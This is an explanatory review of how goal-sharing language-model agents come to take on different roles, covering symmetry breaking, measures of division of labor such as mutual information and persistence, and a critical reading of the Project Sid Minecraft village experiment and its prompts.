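# Spontaneous role specialization among language-model agents pursuing a shared goal

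## What does it mean for agents to specialize spontaneously?

Spontaneous role specialization occurs when AI agents that share a goal take on different kinds of work without being assigned jobs. In *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, 30 agents lived in one village in the video game Minecraft, all with the same personality and the same goal of surviving and running an efficient village. Some became farmers, others miners or guards, and most kept their role throughout the run.

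Agents specialize spontaneously when they take on different jobs that no designer, prompt or coordinating agent assigned. In many multi-agent systems, the designers assign the jobs, so that one agent plans, another executes and another checks. In other cases, researchers put agents in an open environment and watch what structure appears. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two ends of a spectrum, since even tightly scripted systems regularly show behavior that nobody designed.

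### What an agent is made of

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The base model, for example GPT-4o, only turns input into output. Ordinary program code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the action the model picks, and feeds the result back for the next round.

That input has several parts. The prompt is standing text with the agent's name, its goal and its rules. A persona is a piece of the prompt that gives the agent a character, traits or an occupation. Tools are the actions the harness can execute, such as searching the web, running code or swinging a pickaxe. Memory is a store of text or other data from earlier rounds, from which the harness retrieves whatever looks relevant. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, puts the whole arrangement in one line:

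$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent draws its action $a_t$ at random from a probability distribution that depends on the instruction $I$, the current observation $o_t$, the retrieved memory $m_t$ and the model's weights $\theta$ (the numbers set during training). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes its most probable option.

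The weights have no time subscript because most agents run on frozen weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that updating them continually is costly and complex. An agent that has farmed for a week therefore has the same weights it started with. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes such agents as remembering by writing. Whatever makes an agent a farmer tomorrow has to be in its prompt, its surroundings or its stored notes. Two agents on the same base model can differ only through their inputs and random sampling, which is most of what makes spontaneous roles puzzling.

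### Style, specialization, division of labor and job titles

Claims that agents "took on roles" can mean quite different things, and reports often slide between them.

Sometimes the agents differ only in style. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different language models into a group chat to plan a project such as a food-delivery app. A two-line prompt told each agent its name and the names of the others. Two other models coded every message for five traits, including taking the lead, agreeing and going into technical detail, and the agents differed on all five. But an agent that leads and an agent that agrees may still be doing the same work, such as discussing the budget.

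An agent specializes when it concentrates on a few of the available tasks and keeps doing so. A group divides labor when its agents concentrate on different tasks. A village of 30 full-time farmers has 30 specialists but no division of labor. Some groups instead split up each piece of work but reassign the parts every time, so no agent specializes. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found something close to this. Eight agents that chose their own roles came up with 5,006 distinct role names across the experiments and never settled into fixed positions.

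Those 5,006 names are also a reason to be cautious about job titles. A language model can easily give itself a title without changing what it does. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) gave one model various professional labels on data-analysis tasks and found no gain in accuracy over giving it no role. It therefore helps to distinguish an agent's declared role, the job that it claims or that its stated goals imply, from its enacted role, the job that its recorded actions show.

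### The symmetry problem

If two copies of one agent see the same scene, with the same prompt and empty memories, every term in the equation above is identical for both, and so are their probabilities. At temperature 0 they do the same thing. The shared goal doesn't make them act differently, however much the group would gain from dividing the work, because both copies decide to take the same half.

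*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) illustrates this with a two-player game in which each player picks one of two actions and both score only if the actions differ. Two copies of one deterministic policy always choose the same action, so they score zero regardless of how long they train. The underlying result dates to 1980, when Dana Angluin proved that identical processors without identifiers cannot break symmetry deterministically.

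Language models have the same problem. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model clear a table of eight balls. The agents chose simultaneously, could not communicate, and got a ball only if exactly one of them had picked it. At temperature 0, they never completed an episode. Both picked the most conspicuous ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because the labels don't specify which agent should take which balls.

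Raising the temperature separates the agents some of the time, and Yuan and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how often. Suppose both agents draw from the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ targets. They choose the same target with probability $p_1^2 + \dots + p_K^2$, which is smallest when all targets are equally likely, where it equals $1/K$. They therefore choose different targets with probability at most $1 - 1/K$, which is 7/8 for eight balls and 1/2 for two jobs. To clear eight balls in the minimum four steps, the agents must choose different targets every time, and the probability of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. The bound holds for any model, shared prompt and temperature, as long as both agents draw from the same distribution.

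Strict symmetry is a worst case. Agents in a Minecraft village can talk, watch each other and act at different moments. Once two of them have done different things, their memories differ and they are no longer strictly symmetric. Still, agents seem to behave alike by default. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) took a small team with assigned roles, including a planner and an executor, and deleted the role text. On mathematics problems, the share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12 percent to at least 85 percent. Some of that increase came from agents following instructions, because the replacement prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer.

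### What can break the tie

If identical agents cannot diverge by reasoning alone, then any group that divides its work contains some asymmetry, and it is useful to identify that asymmetry.

Persona text is the most obvious place to look for a hidden role assignment. A persona that describes an agent as a farmer assigns it that role. It is less clear whether specialization is spontaneous when the persona says only that the agent likes the outdoors, because this doesn't assign a job but may still determine which agent takes it.

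Much smaller differences in the prompt, even a name or a number, can have the same effect. In Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025), *LoopBench*, agents sat in a ring, each choosing one of two colors and trying to differ from its neighbors. Agents that all follow the obvious rule switch colors together and loop forever. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, one agent wrote itself a rule that in such deadlocks the agent with the smallest ID number switches and the others stay. The ID numbers had nothing to do with colors, but the agent could use them because they differed. Leader and Follower failed on the table of balls because a label breaks a tie only if the agents have a rule for turning labels into shares. When Yuan and colleagues supplied a reasoning scheme that did this, the success rate on targets the agents had to divide reached 99.3 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for agents with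 the same labels and no such scheme. So "identical agents with different names", like those in *Project Sid*, are not quite identical.

Differences between base models could also explain why agents take different roles, since models trained differently tend to respond differently to the same prompt. Only a homogeneous group, whose agents all run on one base model, rules this out. Starting place and tools can matter as much, since an agent that starts in a cave will look like a miner. *Project Sid* also tested agents too far apart to interact, all with the same goal of exploring and gathering items. After 30 minutes, some had fewer than 5 kinds of item and others had 30 to 40, a difference the report attributes mainly to where each agent started.

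Turn order is a source of asymmetry that is easier to overlook. If one agent moves first and the next sees the result, their inputs differ and they are no longer symmetric. But something has to set the order, and Patil and colleagues prove that for identical agents, agreeing on who goes first is the same problem as agreeing on who does what. In practice the harness sets the order, so the designer has introduced the asymmetry, perhaps without meaning to.

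Random sampling can make agents differ without a designer, but by itself it produces differences that don't last. Noise is useful when the agents can see it and respond to it. Patil and colleagues studied small neural networks trained as a team, where each agent drew a random number, showed it to the others and acted according to its rank. When they replaced this scheme with unstructured noise inside the network, the team's win rate fell to 0 percent.

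The remaining candidate is feedback, meaning that an agent's next choice depends on what the others are doing or on what it did before. People usually mean feedback when they call roles "emergent". Unlike the other candidates, it preserves and strengthens differences that already exist. Suppose chance sends one of two identical agents to the field and the other to the mine. The harness records this, so in the next round one agent's prompt mentions farming and the other's mentions mining. Each agent becomes more likely to repeat its task, and after twenty rounds there is a farmer and a miner. If their histories had stayed identical, feedback would have had no difference to strengthen.

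In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. With a plain prompt, the differences between agents amounted to sampling noise and passing drift. Giving the agents personas made the differences stable. Adding an instruction to think about what the others might do sharpened them further, which Riedl interprets as small persona differences turning into self-reinforcing roles. The experiment didn't test that instruction without personas, so it leaves open whether feedback could have built lasting roles from sampling noise alone.

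Training data also seems to help explain which roles appear. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the text language models learn from contains many descriptions of farmers, miners and guards, so the roles in *Project Sid* may be retrieved more than invented. But training data cannot break the tie over which agent takes which role, because 30 copies of one model have all learned from the same text.

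### A published standard

*Project Sid* proposes three criteria for human-like specialization. Agents should choose their roles and move between them autonomously. Their specializations should emerge through interaction and experience, without explicit direction or constraints. Agents should also behave in ways that fit the roles they choose.

These criteria are a reasonable starting point, and they require very different kinds of evidence. A log of actions can show whether behavior fits a role. Reading the prompt is mostly enough to tell whether agents were free to choose and switch roles. Emergence through interaction is a causal claim, so testing it requires a comparison between groups, ideally an ablation, which is an experiment that removes one component to see what depended on it. The emergence criterion is also vague about mixed cases, such as roles that start by chance and persist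 through feedback. It seems fair to count those, since interaction made the roles last. All three criteria apply to individual agents, and the village of 30 farmers could meet every one, so they need a separate measure alongside them of how the group divides its work.

### Why the cause matters

If an agent's role comes from its base model or prompt, the tasks it favors when run alone, with the same prompt and choice of tasks, should roughly predict its role in the group. The same test gives the wrong prediction for roles that come from interaction between agents.

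El Kandoussi found that 4.2 percent of messages showed any of the coded traits when the models worked alone, against 64.3 percent when the same models worked in a group. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or lead. Technical detail is more informative because an agent can supply it alone, yet it appeared in 39 percent of group messages and only 4 percent of solo ones. Even so, the result does not show that interaction causes the differences between agents. Each model may have a fixed disposition that appears only in a group, which would fit the finding that groups made of copies of one model were much more uniform than mixed groups. Testing agents in isolation would miss such a disposition, and someone who observed only a single group run could mistake it for something the group had created.

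Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, started ten agents without preset personalities or memories and reported that they came to differ in behavior and personality as they exchanged messages. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) objects that such studies show that agents differentiate but don't make the mechanism explicit. Repeating the run is a simple first check on the cause. If the same agent takes on a role such as guard every time, something in its prompt, model or starting position determined that. If a different agent takes the role each time, chance determined which one did, and memory or the other agents' responses kept it there.

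## How can division of labor be measured?

To compare two groups, or two runs of one group, researchers need a measure of how far the agents divided their work. Most measures start from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task, where the cell $n_{ij}$ counts how often agent $i$ did task $j$. Dividing every cell by the total $N$ gives $p(i,j)$. Each row then adds up to $p(i)$, agent $i$'s share of all the work, and each column adds up to $p(j)$, task $j$'s share.

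Many of the measures also rely on entropy, which expresses how evenly a total spreads over categories:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when everything falls into one category and highest when the spread is even. With four categories, the maximum is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

### Generalists, specialists and four farmers

Suppose four agents perform 20 actions each. The cells below show how many times each agent farmed, mined, built and guarded, in that order, in three villages.

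| | Generalists | Specialists | All farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |
| Agent B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 20, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |
| Agent C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 20, 0 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |
| Agent D | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |

Role entropy measures how evenly agents are spread over roles, after each agent is assigned a single role, such as the task it does most. *Project Sid* used a version of it. Role entropy is 2 bits for the specialists and 0 for the farmers. None of the generalists has a most frequent task, so their role entropy depends on how roles are assigned. If "generalist" counts as a role, it is 0. If ties are broken at random, it averages 1.32 bits, and anyone who saw only that number would wrongly conclude that the village had some division of labor. The entropy of the pooled actions, $H(T)$, doesn't require assigning roles, but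 it is 2 bits for both generalists and specialists, because both villages put a quarter of their work into each task.

An individual specialization index looks at one agent at a time:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{H(T \mid i)}{\log_2 M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of tasks and $H(T \mid i)$ is the entropy of agent $i$'s row. The index is 0 for the generalists and 1 for the specialists, but it is also 1 for every farmer. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) applies it to the stored preferences of simple learning programs, with a random baseline of about 0.13. Li acknowledges that when all the learners settle on the same niche, every individual score is high even though the population has no diversity.

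The index also uses an even split across tasks as its baseline. If 90 percent of a village's work is farming and three other tasks share the rest equally, an agent that divides its time in the same proportions scores 0.69. Biologists sometimes compare individuals with the group's average instead. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* (Ramesh and Taborsky, 2026) does this for cichlid fish that dig out shelters and drive off egg predators. By its index, the same agent would be a complete generalist.

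Mutual information combines the individual and the group:

$$I(A;T) = \sum_{i,j} p(i,j)\log_2\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)} = H(T) - \sum_i p(i)\,H(T \mid i)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing which agent acted reduces uncertainty about which task it did. It equals the breadth of the group's work minus the average breadth of its members' work. This gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits for the specialists, 2 − 2 = 0 bits for the generalists, and 0 − 0 = 0 bits for the farmers.

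Since the maximum depends on the number of agents and tasks, Root Gorelick and colleagues proposed a normalized version for animal groups in 2004. Ramesh and Taborsky write it as

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(A;T)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(T)}}$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the agents' shares of the work. The specialists score 1 and the generalists 0. The farmers come out as 0/0, as does any group with only one active task or only one worker. Ramesh and Taborsky treat such trials as missing data. That is reasonable for a single trial, but an average over the remaining trials can make a set of groups look more divided than it was.

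The score also depends on the denominator. Suppose eight agents divide four tasks perfectly, two to a task. Mutual information is 2 bits, $H(T)$ is 2 and $H(A)$ is 3. Dividing by $H(T)$ gives 1, because the agent predicts the task exactly. Dividing by $H(A)$ gives 0.67, because the task only narrows the agent down to two candidates. The formula above gives 0.82. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, uses separate indices for how well the individual predicts the task, how well the task predicts the individual, and the overall division of labor. Outside division of labor, *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) used different versions of the measure to score programs that find communities in networks, and the choice of version substantially affected which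 programs scored best.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each agent's mix of tasks lies from the average mix:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_j P_i(j)\log_2\frac{P_i(j)}{\bar P(j)}, \qquad \bar P(j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i P_i(j)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much agents differ in the way they divide their actions among tasks. Let $K$ be the number of agents and $P_i(j)$ the fraction of agent $i$'s actions that went into task $j$. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses the divergence for pairs of trained agents in the cooking game Overcooked. A pair scores 0 if both agents do everything in the same proportions and 1 if their tasks don't overlap. With more agents the maximum is $\log_2 K$, so four agents with no shared tasks score 2 bits, and dividing by $\log_2 K$ restores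 the 0 to 1 scale. When all agents are equally active, the divergence equals the mutual information between agent and task. When they aren't, it still gives an agent with ten actions as much weight as an agent with a thousand.

Cosine similarity compares two agents' profiles $u$ and $v$ directly:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

For counts, the similarity between two agents runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions), and a group's score is the average over all pairs. The entries don't have to be shares of a whole, so the measure suits the group chats that El Kandoussi studied, where one message can both take the lead and go into technical detail.

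| Measure | Generalists | Specialists | All farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role entropy (bits) | depends on the labeling rule | 2 | 0 |
| Entropy of pooled actions (bits) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Individual specialization | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence ÷ $\log_2 4$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

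Individual specialization and Jensen-Shannon divergence together distinguish the three villages. The village of specialists scores high on both measures, the village of generalists scores low on both, and the village of farmers scores high only on individual specialization.

### When one agent does nearly everything

In all three villages each agent does a quarter of the work. Now suppose that in a fourth village agent A farms 77 times, while B mines once, C builds once and D guards once. Every agent has its own task, so individual specialization, normalized mutual information and the rescaled divergence are all 1, and cosine similarity is 0. This village gets the same scores as the village of specialists, although A does 96 percent of the work.

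Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, deal with this by reporting two numbers. Their specialization score is mutual information divided by the smaller of the two entropies. The second number is utilization:

$$U = \frac{H(A)}{\log_2 K}$$

Utilization is 1 when all agents do equal shares of the work and 0 when one agent does everything. It is 0.15 for the lopsided village. A group divides its labor well only if both numbers are high.

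The agents in that study are image-processing networks, and the table counts how often each of four networks did best on each of six kinds of image. When the researchers distributed the training images at random, specialization was 0.011 and utilization was 0.999, so an even workload alone does not show a division of labor. In a run where one network became the best on 90 percent of the images, specialization was 0.08 and utilization was 0.25. Biologists also use the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to measure how unequal workloads are. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* calculates it for foraging trips in bee colonies.

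### Persistence over time

A single round can show a perfect division of labor even if no agent keeps the same job from round to round. If four agents draw four different jobs from a hat every round, role entropy is 2 bits each time. If they instead choose independently at random, so that some jobs are duplicated and others go undone, role entropy still averages 1.32 bits. In both cases, after 100 rounds each agent has done every job roughly equally often, so the mutual information between agent and job is close to 0.

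Pooling a long record exposes random swapping but hides slower changes. If a farmer and a guard trade jobs halfway through a run, their pooled task counts are identical, even though each held a single job throughout each half. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* calculates division of labor for each day and for all days together. High daily values with a low pooled value would mean that individuals changed jobs between days.

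Persistence can also have its own measure. In Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, simulated workers choose repeatedly between two tasks. Let $r$ be the fraction of choices in which a worker repeats its previous task, averaged over workers, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two tasks' shares of the work. Persistence is then

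$$D = \frac{r}{p_1^2 + p_2^2} - 1$$

The denominator is the chance that a worker choosing at random repeats a task, so $D$ is 0 for random choice. If the tasks are equally common, $D$ is 1 when workers never switch and −1 when they always switch. With $M$ tasks, the denominator becomes $c = \sum_j p_j^2$ and the maximum of $D$ changes, to 3 for four equally common tasks, for example. The rescaled form $(r - c)/(1 - c)$ keeps the maximum at 1.

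*Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* defines division of labor as consistency within individuals combined with variability between them, and notes that a single metric has trouble capturing both. For example, if all agents farm for the first half of a run and mine for the second half, $D$ is close to 1 because they almost always repeat their last task and the two tasks are equally common. Yet the agents are all doing the same task at any given moment. A snapshot measure would detect this, so the two measures should be used together.

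When agents' behavior is a number rather than a task, a regression can also measure division of labor. Riedl fitted three models to each group in the number-guessing game. The first let guesses vary only from round to round, the second gave each agent its own constant offset, and the third let each agent's offset drift. If the constant offsets improve the fit significantly, some agents consistently guess higher than others. Letting the offsets drift gave a further significant improvement in 32 percent of groups. Agents that differ only in how fast they adjust can look complementary for a while, so Riedl also tested whether the differences lasted.

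In animals, roles often persist only weakly, even where a group looks well organized. Some of the fish groups that Ramesh and Taborsky studied had normalized mutual information near 1. But when the researchers repeated the test three times, at least a week apart, the same size classes did not reliably do the same work. Consistency, measured as a correlation that would be 1 if it were perfect, averaged 0.18 for digging and 0.10 for defense. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, calls "division of labor" a misleading term for insect colonies because there is little evidence that individuals persistently specialize.

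### How much structure arises by chance

If two agents act once each and choose between two tasks by coin toss, they pick different tasks half the time. The mutual information between agent and task is then 1 bit, the value for a perfect division of labor. Otherwise it is 0, so the average is half a bit even though neither agent has a preference. Because mutual information cannot be negative, chance patterns raise the average instead of canceling out.

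More data shrink the excess. If four agents choose every action at random among four tasks, the measured mutual information averages about 0.42 bits after five actions each, 0.09 after 20 and 0.01 after 200. Unless the counts are very small, the excess is roughly

$$\frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

so it grows with the number of agents and tasks. Normalizing doesn't remove it. *Evaluating accuracy of community detection using the relative normalized mutual information* (2015) shows that two random groupings of the same items have positive normalized mutual information, and more of it when there are more categories. The wasp study included any forager seen on at least five trips, a low threshold by this standard. Riedl, working with short games, reduced the excess by sorting guesses into only two bins and adding half a count to every cell.

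A more general remedy is to estimate how much structure chance would produce in the same data. Researchers can shuffle the agent labels among the entries in the action log, which keeps each agent's number of actions and each task's total but makes any link between agent and task accidental. They then recompute the mutual information and repeat the process 1,000 times. If the real value is higher than 990 of the shuffled ones, chance alone would rarely produce it. Subtracting the shuffled average from the real value gives a corrected estimate. A widely used correction by Vinh and colleagues, described in *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019), also subtracts the average for random labelings. *Two simple movement mechanisms for spatial division of labour in social insects* applies the same logic to ant and honeybee colonies, comparing each observed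 network with 1,000 permuted ones.

The shuffle has to account for tasks that take many consecutive actions. Building a wall might take 20, so an agent that chose its job once, at random, can end up with only building actions in its record. Shuffling single actions breaks up that run, which makes the agent look like a committed specialist compared with the shuffled data. Grouping actions into longer units reduces the problem. Ramesh and Taborsky counted repeated acts by the same fish as one bout if they were no more than ten seconds apart.

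Different shuffles also test different things. One of Riedl's shuffles swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same and breaks only the link between each agent and its habits. Another reorders blocks of rounds in time but keeps the agents' identities. Comparing the two helps distinguish stable roles from agents adjusting to each other or taking turns. Neither shuffle can show where a role came from. For example, 30 agents that started beside 30 different resources would easily show more specialization than a shuffled baseline.

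### What goes into the table

All of this takes the table as given, but someone has to decide what counts as doing a task.

Recorded actions are the most direct evidence of enacted roles. Their main weakness is that the researcher chooses the categories, which can be too broad or too narrow. In Overcooked the raw actions are moving, interacting and waiting, and a cook and a waiter might do all three in similar proportions. Mieczkowski and colleagues therefore converted them into seven larger actions, such as putting onions in the pot or serving soup. But if each field counts as its own task, two farmers doing the same work on neighboring fields appear to have a perfect division of labor. Counting actions can also mislead because it ignores how long they last. A farmer may harvest a hundred times while a guard stands still. Measuring the time spent on each task, as the bee study did, takes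 the guard's work into account.

Messages are easy to collect, but they measure how agents talk, and agents in the same setting tend to talk alike. *Back in Style* (2026) found that conversations with simulated customers were all highly similar because they shared the register of customer service. The useful signal was how much more similar a persona's conversations were to each other than to other personas' conversations. For one OpenAI model playing an "anxious inquirer", the two similarities were 0.62 and 0.47. The same gap, measured between stretches of agents' logs, would be a sensible test of roles. It stays near zero for agents who swap jobs at random, as long as each stretch is short compared with the whole run and long enough to cover several swaps.

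Stated goals are evidence of declared roles, but they can overstate a division of labor because an agent may never act on its goal. Similar wording can also conceal real differences. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) built five personas from posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had them hold a discussion. Three reached the same stated position for reasons that would have led to incompatible behavior. The two with the most similar wording (cosine similarity 0.66) both spoke of relationships, but one meant group trust and community norms, and the other personal meaning.

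Using another language model to label messages makes large logs manageable but introduces systematic errors. El Kandoussi used two judge models from different companies and kept a label only when both assigned it. Their agreement was good, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when a person coded 609 of the messages, the results showed that the judges had systematically mistaken messages addressed to everyone for attempts to cover for a crashed agent. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't establish that their labels are correct. A judge that can see an agent's persona may also base its label on the persona instead of the agent's work.

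Free-text labels, like the thousands of role names in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, are especially likely to inflate the score. If nearly every name occurs only once, a name usually identifies its agent, and mutual information divided by the smaller entropy is close to 1 whatever the agents did. Shuffling reveals the problem, because the shuffled logs score just as high. Researchers can prevent it by choosing a short list of roles before anyone reads the logs.

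## What did the agents in Project Sid do, and what did their prompts tell them?

In the village experiment in *Project Sid*, 30 agents played Minecraft for 20 minutes, about one day of game time. Altera's researchers ran each version of the village three times. They published the agents' configuration and the prompt that generated the agents' goals in an appendix, so readers can check how much of the outcome the researchers had written into them.

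All 30 agents shared the goal of an efficient village and two traits: "You are independent and prefer to work solo" and "You are expressive and let others know what you are doing." Their memories contained the same five places: a village square with a market and town hall, farmland, a forest, a cave with coal, iron and diamonds, and a pasture with sheep and pigs. In the sample configuration, an agent started with an empty inventory, and its coordinates put it about 40 blocks from the farmland, 90 from the forest, 110 from the cave and 250 from the pasture.

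These notes come close to a list of jobs, since farmland suggests farming and a cave full of ore suggests mining, but they don't mention guarding or exploring. Every agent also had the same notes, so they can't explain why one agent farmed while another mined. The agents differed only in their names and possibly in their exact starting points, which Altera doesn't specify for all 30.

### From goals to roles

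The agents ran on an architecture called PIANO, in which ten modules work at the same time and share a common record of the agent's state. One agent's behavior could influence another's role as follows:

1. The social awareness module forms a profile of what each of the other agents is doing and seems to want.
2. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the agent's code puts summaries of the others into a prompt, along with the agent's name, the village goal, its traits and its current subgoal. The model replies with one sentence, which becomes the agent's "social goal".
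3. The agent takes this goal into account when it forms an intention. A single decision-making module, the cognitive controller, makes the high-level choices and passes them to the other modules, so that what the agent says matches what it does.
4. The agent carries out the intention as game actions, such as gathering seeds or crafting a fence.
5. After the run, the researchers gave GPT-4o the logged goals in rolling sets of five, and GPT-4o inferred a role from each set.

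The roles in the main results are therefore declared roles, inferred from what the agents intended and not from what they did.

The timing also means that only a role lasting many minutes is evidence that roles persisted. At one goal every 5 to 10 seconds, an agent produces 120 to 240 goals in a run, and a set of five covers less than a minute. If each set starts one goal after the previous one, neighboring sets share four of their five goals and will usually get the same label.

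### What the researchers found

With the social awareness module, the agents took on varied and mostly lasting roles, including engineer, explorer, blacksmith, farmer, miner and guard. Without it, their roles were similar and changed over time. The entropy of the roles reflected this difference.

High entropy alone is weak evidence that the agents coordinated, because random choice produces it too. If 30 agents each picked one of six roles at random, role entropy would average about 2.46 bits, close to the 2.58 bits of a perfectly even split. Altera doesn't report whether the villages with more varied roles gathered more food or otherwise did better, which might have helped distinguish coordination from chance.

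GPT-4o's labels add some uncertainty. Altera acknowledges that a set of goals sometimes fits several roles. In one of its two examples, an "engineer" had five nearly identical goals about advanced farming techniques, such as an automated farm, and could as easily have been labeled a farmer. If a third of a village farms and GPT-4o calls half of those agents engineers, role entropy rises by a third of a bit even though the agents do the same things. This affects villages with and without the module, so it probably doesn't account for the whole difference between them, but it could distort the comparison if one group wrote vaguer goals. The appendix doesn't include the labeling prompt or a fixed list of roles, and Altera doesn't report having people check the labels.

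The researchers also ran two villages with other goals: to create a military society with advanced technology and strong defenses, and to create an artistic village with thriving culture and architecture. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military village, and curators and collectors only in the artistic one. By Altera's account, the three kinds of village differed only in their starting goal, so these roles came from the prompt. A single agent with the military goal might well have become a scout too. The curators are also less distinctive than they seem. Altera's other example of an ambiguous label is an "explorer" that was collecting items for the village museum and, Altera notes, could have been a curator.

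The last finding concerns actions, so it comes closest to measuring the roles agents enacted. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, fishers crafted fishing rods and boats, and guards and builders crafted fences. Most actions were largely exclusive to one role. Agents with separate modules for talking and acting can promise one thing and do another. In Altera's example, an agent replies "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe and then goes exploring. The action data suggest, however, that PIANO mostly kept agents' actions consistent with their goals.

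It is harder to judge how exclusive the actions were to each role. The researchers scaled the counts within each role and across roles to stop very common and very rare actions from dominating the chart, but this also makes rare actions look important. If one fisher crafts two boats and nobody else crafts any, boat-building is 100 percent exclusive to fishers, even if the fisher spent most of the run chopping wood. Crafting a fence also isn't the same as guarding something. The number of runs the chart covers is unclear, since *Project Sid* gives three simulations in the text and one in the caption.

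### What was in the goal prompt

The goal prompt instructs the agent to find one subgoal that serves the village goal. It then gives the agent's current subgoal and the option to change it, with the instruction "Keep the same subgoal unless you dont have one" or have already accomplished it. This last instruction could explain much of the persistence. One agent in the appendix had the goal "Focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village." That goal has no end, since a village always needs more food, so an agent that follows the instruction will keep it for the rest of the run. This agent repeated the goal five times in nearly the same words, and GPT-4o labeled the agent a farmer each time based on those sentences.

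The prompt also favors specialists because it allows only one subgoal, stated in a single sentence. That leaves an agent little room to plan to farm by day and guard by night. Agents can still change jobs, though. Another agent in the appendix started by farming and breeding animals, then switched to gathering wood, stone and iron.

Another line reads "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder." Altera doesn't explain the ban, but elsewhere lists weak spatial reasoning as a limitation, especially for building structures. The ban removes an obvious job in a growing village, which may push agents toward less obvious ones. It also implies that an agent should choose to be something, which makes the model more likely to treat the question as a choice of occupation. This is hard to reconcile with Altera's own criterion that specialization should emerge "without explicit direction or constraints".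 But the ban is the same for every agent, so it can't determine which of them farms. If the runs in the action chart used this prompt, the ban also wasn't fully effective, because builders appear there too. Either some agents ignored it, or GPT-4o labeled them builders for other reasons.

The summaries of other agents could explain why the roles differed. The prompt has no instruction to pick a job that nobody else is doing and no mention that the village needs variety, which is the best argument for calling the roles spontaneous. But the agent reads about everyone else's activities in the same prompt as a goal that mentions efficiency and a trait that favors working alone. An agent running on a capable model could easily decide to leave the crowded farm and go mining. If the agents updated their goals at different times, that would also help them end up in different roles.

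This combination of traits may be deliberate. Altera's blog post introducing the project, *What is Project Sid?*, reports that groups advanced through Minecraft's technology fastest when agents communicated less and pursued their own goals, but that such agents did badly on tasks that required them to adapt to each other. Altera's solution was for agents to keep their own goals while paying attention to social influence. An agent that prefers to work alone but announces what it is doing fits that description well.

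### What the ablation can and can't explain

According to the appendix, all agents in the specialization experiments had the same traits and location notes. If that includes the agents without social awareness, then the preference for working solo, the location notes, the different names and random sampling were not enough to produce different roles, since all of these were present in the villages where roles were similar. Something the social awareness module supplied made the difference, and this is the most useful result of the experiment.

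The solo trait may still have been necessary, since agents might spread out only if they both know what others are doing and prefer working alone. The researchers didn't test the module with sociable agents or with agents that had no traits.

The persistence result is harder to interpret because Altera didn't publish the prompt that the ablated agents received. If it was the same prompt with an empty list of other agents, the ablated agents also read the instruction to keep their subgoal, yet their roles still changed. The instruction alone would then not be enough to produce stable roles. The ablated agents may have changed roles because, without knowledge of the others, they chose smaller goals. Altera's example of a social goal, "Mine oak planks for shelter", takes a few minutes at most, and the prompt then allows the agent to choose something new.

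If the researchers instead replaced the whole prompt, the ablated agents may never have read the instruction to keep their subgoal, and that one line could account for the entire difference in persistence. Altera's description fits either version. It describes one missing module in the figure caption but missing "social modules" in the text. The ablated agents must have generated some goal, since GPT-4o inferred their roles from goals too, but Altera doesn't report what they read before generating it.

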